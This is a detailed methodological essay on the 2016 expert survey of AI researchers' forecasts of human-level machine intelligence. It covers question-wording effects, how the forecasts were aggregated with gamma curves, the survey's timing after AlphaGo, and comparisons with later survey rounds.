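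As a partial check, the team could have used its demographic data to compare the people who finished each version of part 1. A clear imbalance would show that one version had driven away a particular kind of person. A good match would be less conclusive, since people with identical careers can disagree about AI.

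## Random wordings and the single forecast built from them

The 2016 team randomized the wording of its questions about dates as well as the choice of questions. With the fixed-probabilities wording, it asked half of the respondents in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. With the fixed-years wording, it asked the other half how likely HLMI was to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Questions about occupations and milestones came in the same two wordings, but the fixed-years version used 10, 20 and 50 years.

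A curve can represent a person's beliefs about when an event will happen by showing, for each future year, the chance that it will have happened by then (a cumulative distribution function). With the fixed-probabilities wording, respondents give the years when the curve reaches three set probabilities, and with the fixed-years wording, they give the probabilities for three set years. Someone with a settled curve in mind would describe the same curve either way.

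Respondents' answers depended on the wording of the question. Those who saw the fixed-probabilities wording gave a median of 40 years until a 50% chance of HLMI, while those who saw the fixed-years wording gave a median chance of 30% that HLMI would arrive within 40 years. Without a wording effect, that 30% would have been close to 50%. The comparison needs no curve fitting because both medians concern the same point in time.

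### The same effect in other questions

AI Impacts published the plain medians for both wordings of the questions in part 1.

| | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Years until 10% chance | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 1% | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) | 15 | 40 | 100 |
| Full automation of labor | 0% | 0.01% | 3% | 50 | 90 | 200 |
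| Respondent's choice of a late occupation | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| AI researcher | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Surgeon | 5% | 20% | 50% | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Retail salesperson | 30% | 60% | 91.5% | 5 | 13.5 | 20 |
| Truck driver | 50% | 75% | 95% | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The gap is widest for the job of AI researcher. One group put an even chance of automation 50 years away, while the group given the fixed-years wording put the chance within 50 years at only 10%. AI Impacts notes that the fixed-years wording gave later dates throughout. The one exception is truck drivers, for whom both groups put the 50% point at 10 years and disagreed only about the chances after that.

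The milestones allow a similar check. For 15 of the 32, the fixed-probabilities group gave a median of exactly 10 years until a 50% chance, so the fixed-years group should have given a chance of about 50% within 10 years. Its median was lower for seven of these milestones, 50% for five and higher for three. The gap between the groups was larger at high probabilities. For six milestones, including folding laundry and beating the best StarCraft players, the fixed-probabilities group gave a median of 10 years until a 90% chance, but the fixed-years group gave them median chances of only 40% to 70% within 10 years. Each of these medians summarizes only about 19 people's answers, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one comparison.

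The team knew about the problem before it contacted any researchers. It had piloted the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs, and Grace writes, without giving figures, that most of them showed the same effect there. The pilots suggest the effect isn't peculiar to people who work on AI, and they gave the team a good reason not to rely on one wording.

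In their regression, Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities wording shortened the forecast time to HLMI by about 29%, with a confidence interval from 1% to 49%. The *p*-value of 0.044 is just below the usual threshold and would be weak evidence without the pilots and the other questions. Zhang and colleagues found the effect again in 2019, when the same wording shortened the forecast time by 57%.

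Nobody has established why the wording matters. One reason may be that the fixed-probabilities question assumes the chance will eventually reach 90%. A respondent who doubts this has to invent a date or leave the box empty, but can write low numbers under the fixed-years wording. That can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears for laundry folding, which the median respondent thought 99% likely within 50 years. People who have to name three dates may also tend to keep them close together.

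### Tasks against occupations

The team also randomly assigned respondents to one of two ways of asking when automation would be complete. One group was asked about HLMI directly, and the other was asked about full automation of labor after questions about particular jobs. In their paper on the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues count 259 answers to the HLMI question in 2016 and 97 to the one about full automation. With each group divided between the two wordings, roughly 130 people answered each version of the HLMI question and roughly 48 answered each version of the full automation question.

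Answers depended more on whether the question was about HLMI or full automation than on whether it fixed the probabilities or the years. With fixed probabilities, the median times to a 50% chance of HLMI and of full automation were 50 years apart. With fixed years, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation, a difference Grace describes as "a factor of a thousand".

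The routes differed in several ways. One asked about tasks and the other about occupations, the occupation route began with questions about particular jobs, and only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues consider whether this instruction could explain the gap, since people might expect a war or another catastrophe to interrupt research. It can't explain most of the gap. To lower a 10% chance within 20 years to 0.01%, respondents would have to be about 99.9% sure that a disruption would stop AI research in time.

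The answers about AI researchers are more informative. AI research is one of the tasks that machines must master for HLMI, so it shouldn't take longer than HLMI, yet respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and of machines mastering AI research within 50. So the delay appeared before anyone reached the question about full automation. People may think of more obstacles when they picture a specific job than when they consider "every task" in the abstract.

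Grace and colleagues suggest, based on testing the questions, that respondents may also have interpreted the two definitions differently. Respondents may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or assumed, contrary to the instructions, that full automation requires employers to adopt the machines.

People still disagree about how much of the gap is due to wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post about a different survey, attributed the gap in the 2023 round essentially to the change from "tasks" to "occupations", which overlooks the job questions and the instruction about disruption. One of the researchers behind the criticized survey replied that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent. If they aren't, some of the gap reflects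 a real difference between two events. The gap persisted in the 2024 round, when the two dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site.

### The route through a respondent's own subfield

The questions about progress in a respondent's own area gave the team a third route to a date. The team took the idea from the economist Robin Hanson, who had found that it suggested much later dates than direct questions did. If an area has covered a fraction $f$ of the distance to human-level ability in the $T$ years since the respondent entered it, and continues at the same speed, the time remaining is

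$$T\,\frac{1-f}{f}.$$

For a respondent with six years in the field, the median, an answer of 10% implies another 54 years, 5% implies 114, and 30% implies 14. Few people can judge such a fraction to within five points, so each person's implied date is very uncertain.

AI Impacts explains that the team used three methods to reduce the influence of unknown biases in any one of them. Hanson's approach avoids asking people to imagine the far future, but it assumes steady progress. About two-thirds of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and if that acceleration continued, the implied dates would be too late. The questions also cover one area at a time, whereas the date of HLMI would depend on the slowest area.

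Probably only about a third of respondents received these questions, after they had forecast HLMI or full automation. AI Impacts published a graph of the implied dates, but the team did not include those dates in the 45-year forecast.

### What the random assignment can establish

Every respondent has two potential answers to a question, one for each wording, but the team could observe only one, so nobody can calculate how the wording affected a particular person. Because the team assigned the wordings at random, the difference between the two groups' average answers is an estimate of the average effect among respondents.

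The reduction may vary a lot between respondents. If the fixed-years wording lowers the stated chance of HLMI within 40 years by 20 points on average, it might lower every answer by 20 points, or lower two-fifths of the answers by 50 points and leave the rest unchanged. The estimate also applies only to people who answered the survey, though other groups would probably react in much the same way, given the results of the pilots and the 2019 survey.

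Randomization can't show which wording produces the more accurate forecast, because there is no correct answer to compare the forecasts against. The team found no clear guidance in earlier research either. According to Grace and colleagues, recent surveys about HLMI had used fixed probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting had used fixed years. Only outcomes can show which wording is more accurate, and the milestones could eventually provide enough of them for a comparison. But the wording that produces more accurate forecasts about poker programs may not do so for HLMI.

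### Errors in the questions and the paper

The fixed-years question about HLMI should have asked about 50 years, like the questions about occupations and milestones. It asked about 40 because of a typing error, which AI Impacts acknowledges in a note under its table. As a result, readers can compare the chances of HLMI and full automation directly at 10 and 20 years, but not at the longest interval. The mistake also had a benefit, since the clearest evidence of the wording effect, 50% against 30%, depends on the question having asked about 40 years. (The 2023 questionnaire still asked about 40, as AI Impacts records.)

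In the 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues say the fixed-years questions asked about 10, 25 and 50 years, but that combination appears nowhere in the questionnaire that AI Impacts printed out. Zhang and colleagues, whose team included two of the people behind the 2016 survey, confirm that the HLMI question asked about 10, 20 and 40 years, so the 2017 paper's description is almost certainly wrong.

Those intervals would affect the results only if they were used in the calculation, not just in the description. Answers about 20 and 40 years would then be treated as answers about 25 and 50, which would stretch the fixed-years forecasts by a quarter. There is no sign that this happened. Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 data with another pooling method and got a 50% date of 2058, close to the original 2061.

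The sources also disagree about full automation. AI Impacts gives a median of 90 years until a 50% chance of it, and the paper's summary table gives 100. Only about 48 people received that version of the question, and most people answer such questions in round numbers, so including or excluding a few answers could explain the difference.

### From three answers to one forecast

Half of the raw answers were years and half were probabilities, so the team turned each person's answers into a complete curve and then averaged the curves.

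Each respondent supplied three points, every one of them a number of years $t$ paired with a probability $p$. To draw a curve near these points, the team used the gamma distribution, a standard formula for waiting times:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/s} x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx.$$

Here $F(t)$ is the chance that the event has happened within $t$ years, $k$ controls the shape of the curve, $s$ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For each respondent, a computer searched for the $k$ and $s$ that made the curve fit best, which under the method of least squares means minimizing

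$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(p_j - F(t_j)\bigr)^2.$$

The aggregate forecast is the average height of all $n$ respondents' curves in each year:

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t).$$

The average curve for HLMI reaches 50% after 45 years, which is the survey's headline figure. Grace warns that "median" in the paper refers to this 50% point, not the middle respondent's answer. The 40-year median for the fixed-probabilities wording is an ordinary median of respondents' answers.

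The paper's chart also shows the bootstrapped 95% confidence interval for the average curve. Adamczewski (2024) points out that casual readers may mistake this interval for the range of expert opinion (*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data). The range of opinion is far wider; in 2023, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the entire chart.

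### How well the gamma curve fits

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski found that when the fit was poor, the curve tended to match two of a respondent's points and miss the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This can happen because least squares measures error only by the difference in percentage points. Raising a 90% forecast to 100% adds the same error as raising a 50% forecast to 60%, even though it removes all of the respondent's remaining doubt.

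Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the individual fits extremely poor. But when he used curves that passed through all three points, the average curve hardly changed. He analyzed the 2023 answers, but the team used the same formula in 2016, so the choice of curve probably had little effect on the 45-year figure.

The gamma formula also assumes that the event will happen eventually. As Zhang and colleagues note, some respondents may think that HLMI will never exist, and a curve that always climbs toward 100% can't represent that belief. The assumption matters most in the distant future, so the chart is less trustworthy there than in the first few decades. As a check, the team also drew a smooth line through all the respondents' points without the gamma formula.

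### An illustration with two curves

A simplified example shows how combining the wordings produces a date between them. It is an illustration and not the survey's own calculation, which used a separate curve for every respondent. With $k = 2$, the gamma formula becomes

$$F(t) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{t}{s}\right)e^{-t/s}.$$

Setting $s$ to 23.8 years gives a curve that roughly fits the median answers to the fixed-probabilities wording. The curve gives chances of 13%, 50% and 92% at 15, 40 and 100 years, compared with 10%, 50% and 90% in the median answers. Setting $s$ to 36.5 years roughly fits the fixed-years wording, giving 3%, 11% and 30% at 10, 20 and 40 years, compared with medians of 1%, 10% and 30%.

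| Years from 2016 | Fixed-probabilities curve | Fixed-years curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 3% | 5% |
| 20 | 21% | 11% | 16% |
| 40 | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 49 | 61% | 39% | 50% |
| 61 | 73% | 50% | 61% |
| 100 | 92% | 76% | 84% |

The two curves reach 50% after 40 and 61 years, and their average does so after about 49. In this example, the choice of wording moves the date by 21 years. A team using only one wording would have published one of those dates without knowing about the other.

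The example's average reaches 10% after about 15 years, but the survey's aggregate forecast reached 10% after 9. The gap arises because replacing many people with two curves loses the disagreement among them. If nine people give HLMI a 1% chance within 10 years and the tenth person gives it 90%, the median is 1% but the average is 9.9%. A few people who expect HLMI very soon can therefore determine the early part of the average curve.

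### Why average the curves and not the dates

Averaging dates would have given these few people less influence, but it would have given far too much to those at the other extreme. According to Adamczewski, the mean answer in 2023 for the time until a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, because some respondents had written enormous numbers, while the median was 50 years. A probability can't go above 100%, so no single respondent can distort an average of probabilities this badly.

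Averaging probabilities has its own weakness, because differences between very small probabilities barely change the result. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasts of 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%. Changing the lower one to 0.1% reduces the average only to 5.05%. Respondents who were almost certain that full automation wouldn't come within 20 years therefore had little more effect on the average than those who thought it merely unlikely.

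An average can also hide a divided group. Suppose half the respondents were certain HLMI would come within 30 years and the other half were certain it would take at least 90. The average curve would stay at 50% from year 30 to year 90, and one person changing sides would determine whether the headline date was 30 years away or more than 90. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander noted that several respondents plotted in the paper seemed almost certain of HLMI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. The HLMI answers are spread out rather than split into two camps. Adamczewski did find such a split in the 2023 answers about full automation, where many people's curves were close to either 0% or 100% in 2080 and 2100.

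Zhang and colleagues prefer to draw a single curve from the median $k$ and the median $s$. They cite evidence that this makes forecasts more accurate, and it is less sensitive to outliers. It also produces a steeper curve, which makes the group look more confident. Adamczewski uses the median height of the curves in each year, but has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement. The two methods put the 2016 midpoint only three years apart, at 2058 and 2061, a much smaller difference than the wording of the question made.

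### The case for averaging the two wordings

Grace and colleagues averaged the wordings because they had no reason to trust one more than the other. This was sensible, because if fixed probabilities make people's forecasts too early and fixed years make them too late, the errors partly cancel. Even if they don't, the average can't be further from the truth than the worse of the two.

The average of the two wordings' forecasts can easily be further from the truth than the better forecast. If one wording gave dates 10 years too early and the other gave dates 30 years too early, the average would be about 20 years too early. The data don't show whether the truth lies between the two. The team gave them equal weight because it didn't know which was better, and more respondents would not have helped it find out.

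The average also makes comparisons with older surveys harder. Müller and Bostrom asked only for the years that matched fixed probabilities, so part of the difference between their dates and the 45-year figure comes from the half of the 2016 respondents who were given fixed years instead. Grace avoided this problem by using the 40-year median for the comparison. The headline figure doesn't show the effect of wording, but a supplementary chart in the paper has a separate curve for each version of the question.

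### The case for leaving out full automation

The team combined the answers to the two wordings but kept HLMI and full automation separate, with a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation within 122. This was reasonable because the definitions are not identical, the full automation questions came after a series of others, far fewer people answered them, and HLMI is closer to what earlier surveys had asked. The paper's abstract mentions both dates.

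But the team's argument for averaging the wordings also applies here. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ, so they have no evidence that the HLMI answers are better. Alexander concluded from the gap, which readers cannot see from the 45-year figure alone, that it is hard to claim AI experts have a strong opinion about the date.

Adamczewski argues that publishing two numbers doesn't make readers remember both. He looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation; six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. He therefore recommends combining the questions in a single headline forecast. For 2023, his combined forecast reaches 50% in 2073, compared with the published dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation.

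A rough calculation illustrates how combining the two forecasts would have changed the 2016 headline. If two curves of the same kind as before reach 50% at 45 and 122 years, their equally weighted average reaches 50% after about 71 years. Weighting them by number of respondents, 259 and 97, gives about 56 years. The combined date would therefore have depended heavily on the weighting, another choice that the data couldn't settle, and it would have merged two questions that may not mean the same thing. Reporting both dates, with the number of respondents for each, avoids that choice.

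## Asking researchers seven weeks after AlphaGo's match

AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in a match that ended on 15 March 2016. The first survey responses came in exactly seven weeks after the match and the last fifteen weeks after it, so every respondent made their forecasts about AI soon after a famous success.

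| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | ICML |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, a professional player, in private |
| December 2015 | NIPS |
| January 2016 | DeepMind announces the win over Fan Hui |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo plays Lee Sedol |
| 30 March 2016 | Grace asks the public for examples of things AI can't yet do |
| 3 May 2016 | First answers to the survey |
| 17 May 2016 | Apparent date of the final questionnaire |
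| 28 June 2016 | Last answers |
| 24 May 2017 | Preprint, in the week AlphaGo beats the reigning world champion |

Everyone on the list had qualified before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, so the program did not affect whom the team invited. It may have affected who replied, if excitement about the match made some people keener to answer a survey on AI progress.

### How surprising the win was

Go has more possible positions than there are atoms in the visible universe, so a program can't win by checking every line of play. AlphaGo used neural networks, trained on human games and on games against itself, to choose which moves to examine. According to Future Timeline (2017), a website about technological change, computer scientists and futurists had expected AI to need at least two more decades to master the game.

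Some people who had looked at the trend expected it much sooner. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from computer Go's past progress and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year off. Nick Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate. In 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, said it would take five years at most. But progress had slowed in the years just before AlphaGo, so Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had redone his calculation in 2015.

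The win came about a year later than Yamashita had predicted in 2011, about four years before Bowling's limit, and about two decades earlier than the most cautious forecasts. These forecasts don't show what the typical NIPS or ICML author expected.

### Passing excitement and lasting lessons

A period effect is a shift in a survey's answers caused by events at the time. The kind that would distort the 2016 forecasts is temporary. After a plane crash, for example, people may overestimate the danger of flying for a few weeks and then go back to their old view. But if investigators find a design fault in the aircraft, people have learned something about the danger, and their estimates should stay higher.

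AlphaGo's match may have briefly excited researchers, leading them to name earlier dates than they would have in a quieter year. In that case, the 45-year figure is a poor record of their settled views. Or they may have learned from the match that the methods of the day were stronger than they had thought, in which case the figure is a fair record of their views and older surveys are out of date. Both possibilities would produce the same answers in May and June 2016, so the survey can't distinguish them.

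### The argument that the match shortened forecasts

The claim that AlphaGo made the HLMI dates earlier depends on five premises:

1. Respondents knew about the match when they answered.
2. AlphaGo won sooner than they had expected.
3. They took the win as a sign that AI in general was advancing faster than they had thought.
4. They moved their dates for HLMI closer as a result.
5. The change had not worn off by May or June.

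Machine learning researchers almost certainly knew about the match, and many were probably surprised by it. It is much less clear that they drew a lesson about AI in general. Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, and a program can practice by playing itself millions of times. Researchers would know that folding laundry has none of these advantages.

The milestone forecasts are a weak test of whether the optimism was confined to games. AI Impacts' medians for the fixed-probabilities wording give eight of the 32 milestones a 50% chance of becoming feasible in under six years. Four of those eight involve playing games (poker, Angry Birds, StarCraft and half of the Atari games), compared with seven of the full 32. This is what one would expect if AlphaGo had made researchers optimistic about games in particular. But games are also convenient for AI research, and the same people might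 have predicted in 2014 that games would come first.

Even a researcher who became more optimistic about many tasks had little reason to forecast an earlier date for HLMI, because HLMI requires machines to do every task. The date depends on the last task machines learn to do, which is unlikely to be a board game.

The effect on the average also depends on how many respondents the argument applies to. If the match led a quarter of them to cut their estimated time to HLMI by 20% and had no effect on the rest, the average estimate would fall by about 5%, or two years in 40. This is much smaller than the effect of changing the question's wording.

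### The missing comparison

The team couldn't measure how the match affected answers, because it had no answers from before the match or from similar people who hadn't heard of it. Machine learning researchers who hadn't heard of AlphaGo by May 2016 would have been very hard to find, and very unusual.

The list of authors was complete by December 2015, so a team with a finished questionnaire could have written to a random half of them at the start of January, before the match, and to the other half in April. But Grace was still collecting ideas for milestones two weeks after the match, so this team could not have done this.

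If excitement about the match was fading, people who answered in late June should have given later dates than people who answered in early May. The team may be able to check this, since the survey software presumably recorded when each response arrived, but it hasn't published such a comparison. The result would be hard to interpret because people who answer at once may differ from people who answer after a reminder. The comparison would also miss any effect that lasted through the whole field period.

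In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. This gives no sign that optimism had faded, though AI had also advanced in the meantime.

### Later dates than before AlphaGo

The simplest objection to the argument is that forecasts of HLMI did not get earlier. The 2016 respondents gave a later date than the people Müller and Bostrom had surveyed before AlphaGo existed. Scott Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex in 2017, had expected an earlier date because nearly everyone agreed that progress had been faster than expected.

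This doesn't show that the match had no effect, because other things changed between the two surveys. The difference in dates has at least three parts:

$$\text{difference} = D + S + E,$$

where $D$ is the effect of the stricter definition of HLMI, $S$ is the effect of asking different people, and $E$ is the effect of everything that happened in between, including AlphaGo. Müller and Bostrom's pooled median was 2040. Forty years from 2016 is 2056, so the difference is 16 years. If the definition and the sample together added 26 years, events took away 10. If they added only 10, events added 6. One equation can't determine three unknowns.

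Grace attributed some of the difference to the definition. Alexander thought the sample was a more likely explanation, because Müller and Bostrom had included people from what he called "wackier subbranches" of the field. He pointed out that the most-cited authors, the most mainstream group they surveyed, had given 2050, which is closer to the 2016 result.

Toby Walsh's survey favors Alexander's explanation. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, he polled people in late January and early February 2017, more than ten months after the match, and used Müller and Bostrom's easier definition. His AI experts and roboticists still gave median dates in the 2060s. If the stricter definition were the main reason for the late date in 2016, Walsh's respondents should have given dates nearer 2040.

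The two surveys don't settle the matter. Walsh also asked about the automation of various occupations, and in the 2016 survey, people who had just considered particular jobs gave much later dates. If Walsh's respondents answered the occupation questions first, those questions may have led them to give later dates and hidden the effect of the easier definition. If there was a period effect, Walsh's date could also have been later because the excitement had passed by 2017. The surveys are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it.

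### AlphaGo in the questionnaire

The questionnaire itself did not prompt people to think of AlphaGo before they forecast HLMI. In the printout from AI Impacts, the program's name appears only in the Go milestone in part 5, after the HLMI question in part 1. Each respondent saw four of the 32 milestones, so only about one in eight saw the Go item. The printout doesn't show whether people could return to earlier pages and change their answers, but even if they could, few would have had this reason to.

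That rules out the survey's text as an influence on the HLMI answers, but the news respondents had been reading since January could still have influenced them.

The Go item could have affected answers to later questions, such as those on AI safety, and perhaps to the other milestones shown with it. If it did, it may well have made AI look less impressive, because respondents read that AlphaGo had "probably played a hundred million games of self-play", about 2,000 times the 50,000 games that Lee Sedol, whom it beat, had probably played in his life.

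Several other milestones come with similar notes on what AI could do at the time. According to the item on quickly learning to play Atari games, an earlier system had beaten professional game testers at 47% of the games, but only after hundreds of hours of play. The item on recognizing an object from a single picture includes a note that neural networks often needed hundreds of pictures. Such notes give everyone the same starting point and also remind people how slowly the systems of 2016 learned.

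### What the Go milestone asked

The Go milestone is for AI to beat the best players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played", which makes it a test of learning from limited experience. By May 2016 it would have been pointless to ask simply when AI would beat them.

AlphaGo examines many possible continuations before each move, as human players do in their heads, and the item doesn't specify whether a long continuation counts as a game.

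Respondents thought the task was fairly hard, but their estimates depended on how the question was worded. Those given fixed probabilities gave a median of 8.5 years until a 50% chance. Those given fixed years gave median chances of 25% within 20 years and 60% within 50, which puts the 50% point at roughly 40 years. The paper's averaged curve reaches 50% after 17.6 years, which matches neither group's median answers. Only 42 people forecast this milestone, so each wording had about 21 answers.

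A reader who overlooks the limit on training will think the experts expected AI to master Go around 2034, even though it had already done so. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this misreading with the label "Go (same training as human)", but the condition is easy to miss on a chart of many milestones. The timing of the preprint also made confusion likely, since AlphaGo was in the news that same week for beating the world champion.

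Gotcha!, a company website, made this mistake in 2019. It reported that researchers expected AI to reach human level at Go about 12 years after 2016, and said this was wrong because AlphaGo was already the best in the world. Its figure of 12 years also differs from the paper's 17.6.

InsideHook, an online magazine, encouraged the same misreading with a different mistake. It reported that the predictions were "Made in 2015", possibly because the researchers had qualified for the survey through papers published that year. Anyone who believes that date will naturally take the Go item for a failed forecast of AlphaGo's victory, but the team wrote it with that victory in mind.

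Alexander's later essay and *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) both describe the item correctly, including the limit of about 50,000 games. The 2023 paper counts the milestone as still unmet in February 2023, almost seven years after Lee Sedol's defeat.

### The initial round

Respondents may not all have answered the same questionnaire. The surviving printout seems to date from 17 May, two weeks into the field period, and its heading, "AI Survey 12 – final", suggests eleven earlier drafts. AI Impacts mentions an initial round in a note, and that round affected at least one question, about whether machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological progress.

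The most likely explanation is that the team tried the survey on a small first batch of researchers, made some changes and then wrote to the rest. But 17 May could also be the day someone renamed or exported the file. AI Impacts does not publish the earlier version, the number of people who received it or a list of what changed.

Leaving out the affected answers was the right decision for that question, and the lack of a similar note elsewhere suggests that the team didn't knowingly mix different versions of the HLMI question. If it did so by accident, the error would be small. For example, if 30 of the 259 people who forecast HLMI saw a version that made their times 20% shorter, the average time would be about 2% too short, or about one year out of 45.

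The initial round is a bigger obstacle to comparing early respondents with late ones. The people who answered soonest after AlphaGo's match may also have seen different questions, so a difference between the two groups could come from the timing or the questions. The initial round might also help explain why the published numbers of respondents disagree, if some counts include it and others don't, but no source confirms this.

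### From years to calendar dates

Respondents gave a number of years from the day they answered, or the chance of something happening "in 10 years", rather than a calendar date. To convert these answers to dates, readers have to count from 2016, since all the answers came in between May and June of that year. But the team published nearly a year later, and some writers counted from 2017.

| Forecast | Years | From 2016 | From 2017 | Dates in print |
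|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8 | 2024 | 2025 | 2024 (paper's abstract) |
| Bestselling book | 33 | 2049 | 2050 | 2049 (paper's abstract) |
| HLMI, median for fixed probabilities | 40 | 2056 | 2057 | 2057 (AI Impacts), 2056 (*Scoring forecasts*) |
| HLMI, aggregate forecast | 45 | 2061 | 2062 | 2062 (Slate Star Codex), 2061 (Alexander's later essay) |
| Full automation of labor, aggregate forecast | 122 | 2138 | 2139 | 2139 (Slate Star Codex), 2138 (Alexander's later essay) |

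The abstract's milestone dates use 2016 as the base year, as the first two rows show. Grace's June 2017 post and the later version of the paper both give 2057 for HLMI, which fits only if one counts from 2017. Counting from 2016 would give 2056. The abstract may have contributed to the confusion, because it gives calendar years for the milestones but says HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving "in 45 years", without stating when the 45 years begin. A reader in 2017 would naturally count from 2017. Alexander seems to have done so in his first article, but he used 2016 in the second.

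Counting the forecasts from 2017 instead of 2016 is a trivial error for HLMI, since the two wordings of the question produced forecasts that differ by far more than a year. The error matters for the nearest milestones, such as winning the World Series of Poker. The median forecast for that was three years, so an extra year makes the wait a third longer.

The definition of a milestone can add another year, because a task counts as feasible when a leading lab could implement it in less than a year. A forecast of ten years from mid-2016 therefore means a lab could start by mid-2026 and finish by mid-2027. *Scoring forecasts*, written about six and a half years after the survey, allowed for this by checking only the forecasts for the first five and a half years.

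## Comparing the 2016 answers with later rounds

The 2016 forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, and the December 2024 forecast gave the same chance within 18 years. Portfolio describes this as a shrinking horizon. However, AI Impacts questioned different people in the two rounds, drew them from a longer list of venues the second time, and got answers from a smaller share of them. Some of the change may come from who answered rather than from researchers changing their minds.

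### What a fair comparison needs

A difference between two rounds measures a change of opinion only if both rounds cover the same population, ask the same questions and have similar nonresponse.

Surveys that invite people by the same rule can still reach different populations. The 2022 team contacted about 4,271 people, a random half of the year's NeurIPS and ICML authors, so the full list would have had roughly 8,500 people, five times as many as in 2016. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so about half had started after the 2016 survey closed. If the people who join a field are more optimistic about it than those who leave, the average forecast will get earlier without anyone changing their mind.

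Nonresponse bias does not distort a comparison between rounds if it stays the same. If enthusiasts are overrepresented to the same degree in both rounds, both dates are too early by about the same amount, and the difference between them is still roughly correct. A falling response rate by itself changes the bias only slightly. For example, if respondents' dates are always ten years earlier than those nonrespondents would give, the bias is 7.9 years at the 2016 response rate of 21% and 9 years at a rate of 10%, so the comparison is off by about one year. A change in which kinds of people respond could distort the comparison much more.

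| Survey | Whom the team invited | Contacted | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors | 1,634 | 352 | 22% |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| 2022 | A random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | Authors at six venues | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

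### The 2019 survey

Three years later, Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences, a similar population. They received 524 answers but used only 296 in their forecasts. They left out 214 people who had skipped the forecasting questions, 12 whose probabilities didn't rise over time as they should, and 2 whose answers were unintelligible. The forecasts therefore used answers from only 11% of the people they contacted.

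The questions had changed more. The new definition required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than a typical paid worker. This is easier to satisfy than the 2016 definition, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers. People whose opinions hadn't changed should have given an earlier date, but the 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 when Zhang's team applied its own pooling method to the 2016 answers. Researchers may have become more pessimistic about the pace of progress, with the easier definition offsetting the change, or the definition may have made little difference to how they answered. AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own because the questions were reworded.

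The team also changed the milestones from when a task would be feasible to when someone would achieve it and make it public. This makes it easier to tell whether a forecast has come true, but it also makes the milestones harder to reach, because a task has to be feasible before anyone can achieve it. The new wording could therefore explain later dates in 2019, but not the earlier dates that Zhang and colleagues found for 13 of the 18 milestones they compared.

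They write that in such cases we can be certain that researchers' beliefs have changed. This is too strong, because different people answered in the two years and each milestone received only 36.5 forecasts on average. Whether the differences were statistically significant also depended on which test the team used.

The calculation also has to stay the same, as the milestone for writing a bestselling novel shows. Zhang's team reports that the forecast moved 25 years earlier, from 2059 to 2034. But the abstract of the 2017 paper gives 2049 for the same 2016 answers, because the original team pooled them differently. Comparing the two published papers would therefore show a shift of only 15 years.

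### Asking the same people again

Zhang's team also wrote to all 352 of the 2016 respondents. A survey that returns to the same people, called a panel, can show whether the average forecast moved because people changed their minds or because different people answered.

For this group, the team kept the 2016 definition of HLMI, including the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Panel members also forecast the same milestones as before. Of the 84 people who replied, the team could match 49 to their earlier answers to the same HLMI question.

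In 2016 the panel's 50% date was 2062. Three years later it was 2076, so the expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57. One would expect the date to have moved earlier if progress in AI had been steadily making researchers more optimistic.

The change was not statistically significant, and with 49 people only a very large change would have been. If the changes in individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 60 years, which is plausible when some people name dates centuries away, the average change would have a margin of error of about 17 years. The panel therefore gives weak evidence that these researchers became more pessimistic, and somewhat better evidence that they didn't become much more optimistic.

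The panel does not represent the field well. Its 49 members make up 3% of the people the 2016 team contacted, and they had chosen to take part twice. Few had studied in Asia, and researchers who had tended to give earlier forecasts. The panel also has no newcomers, so it would miss changes in the field's opinion caused by younger researchers replacing older ones.

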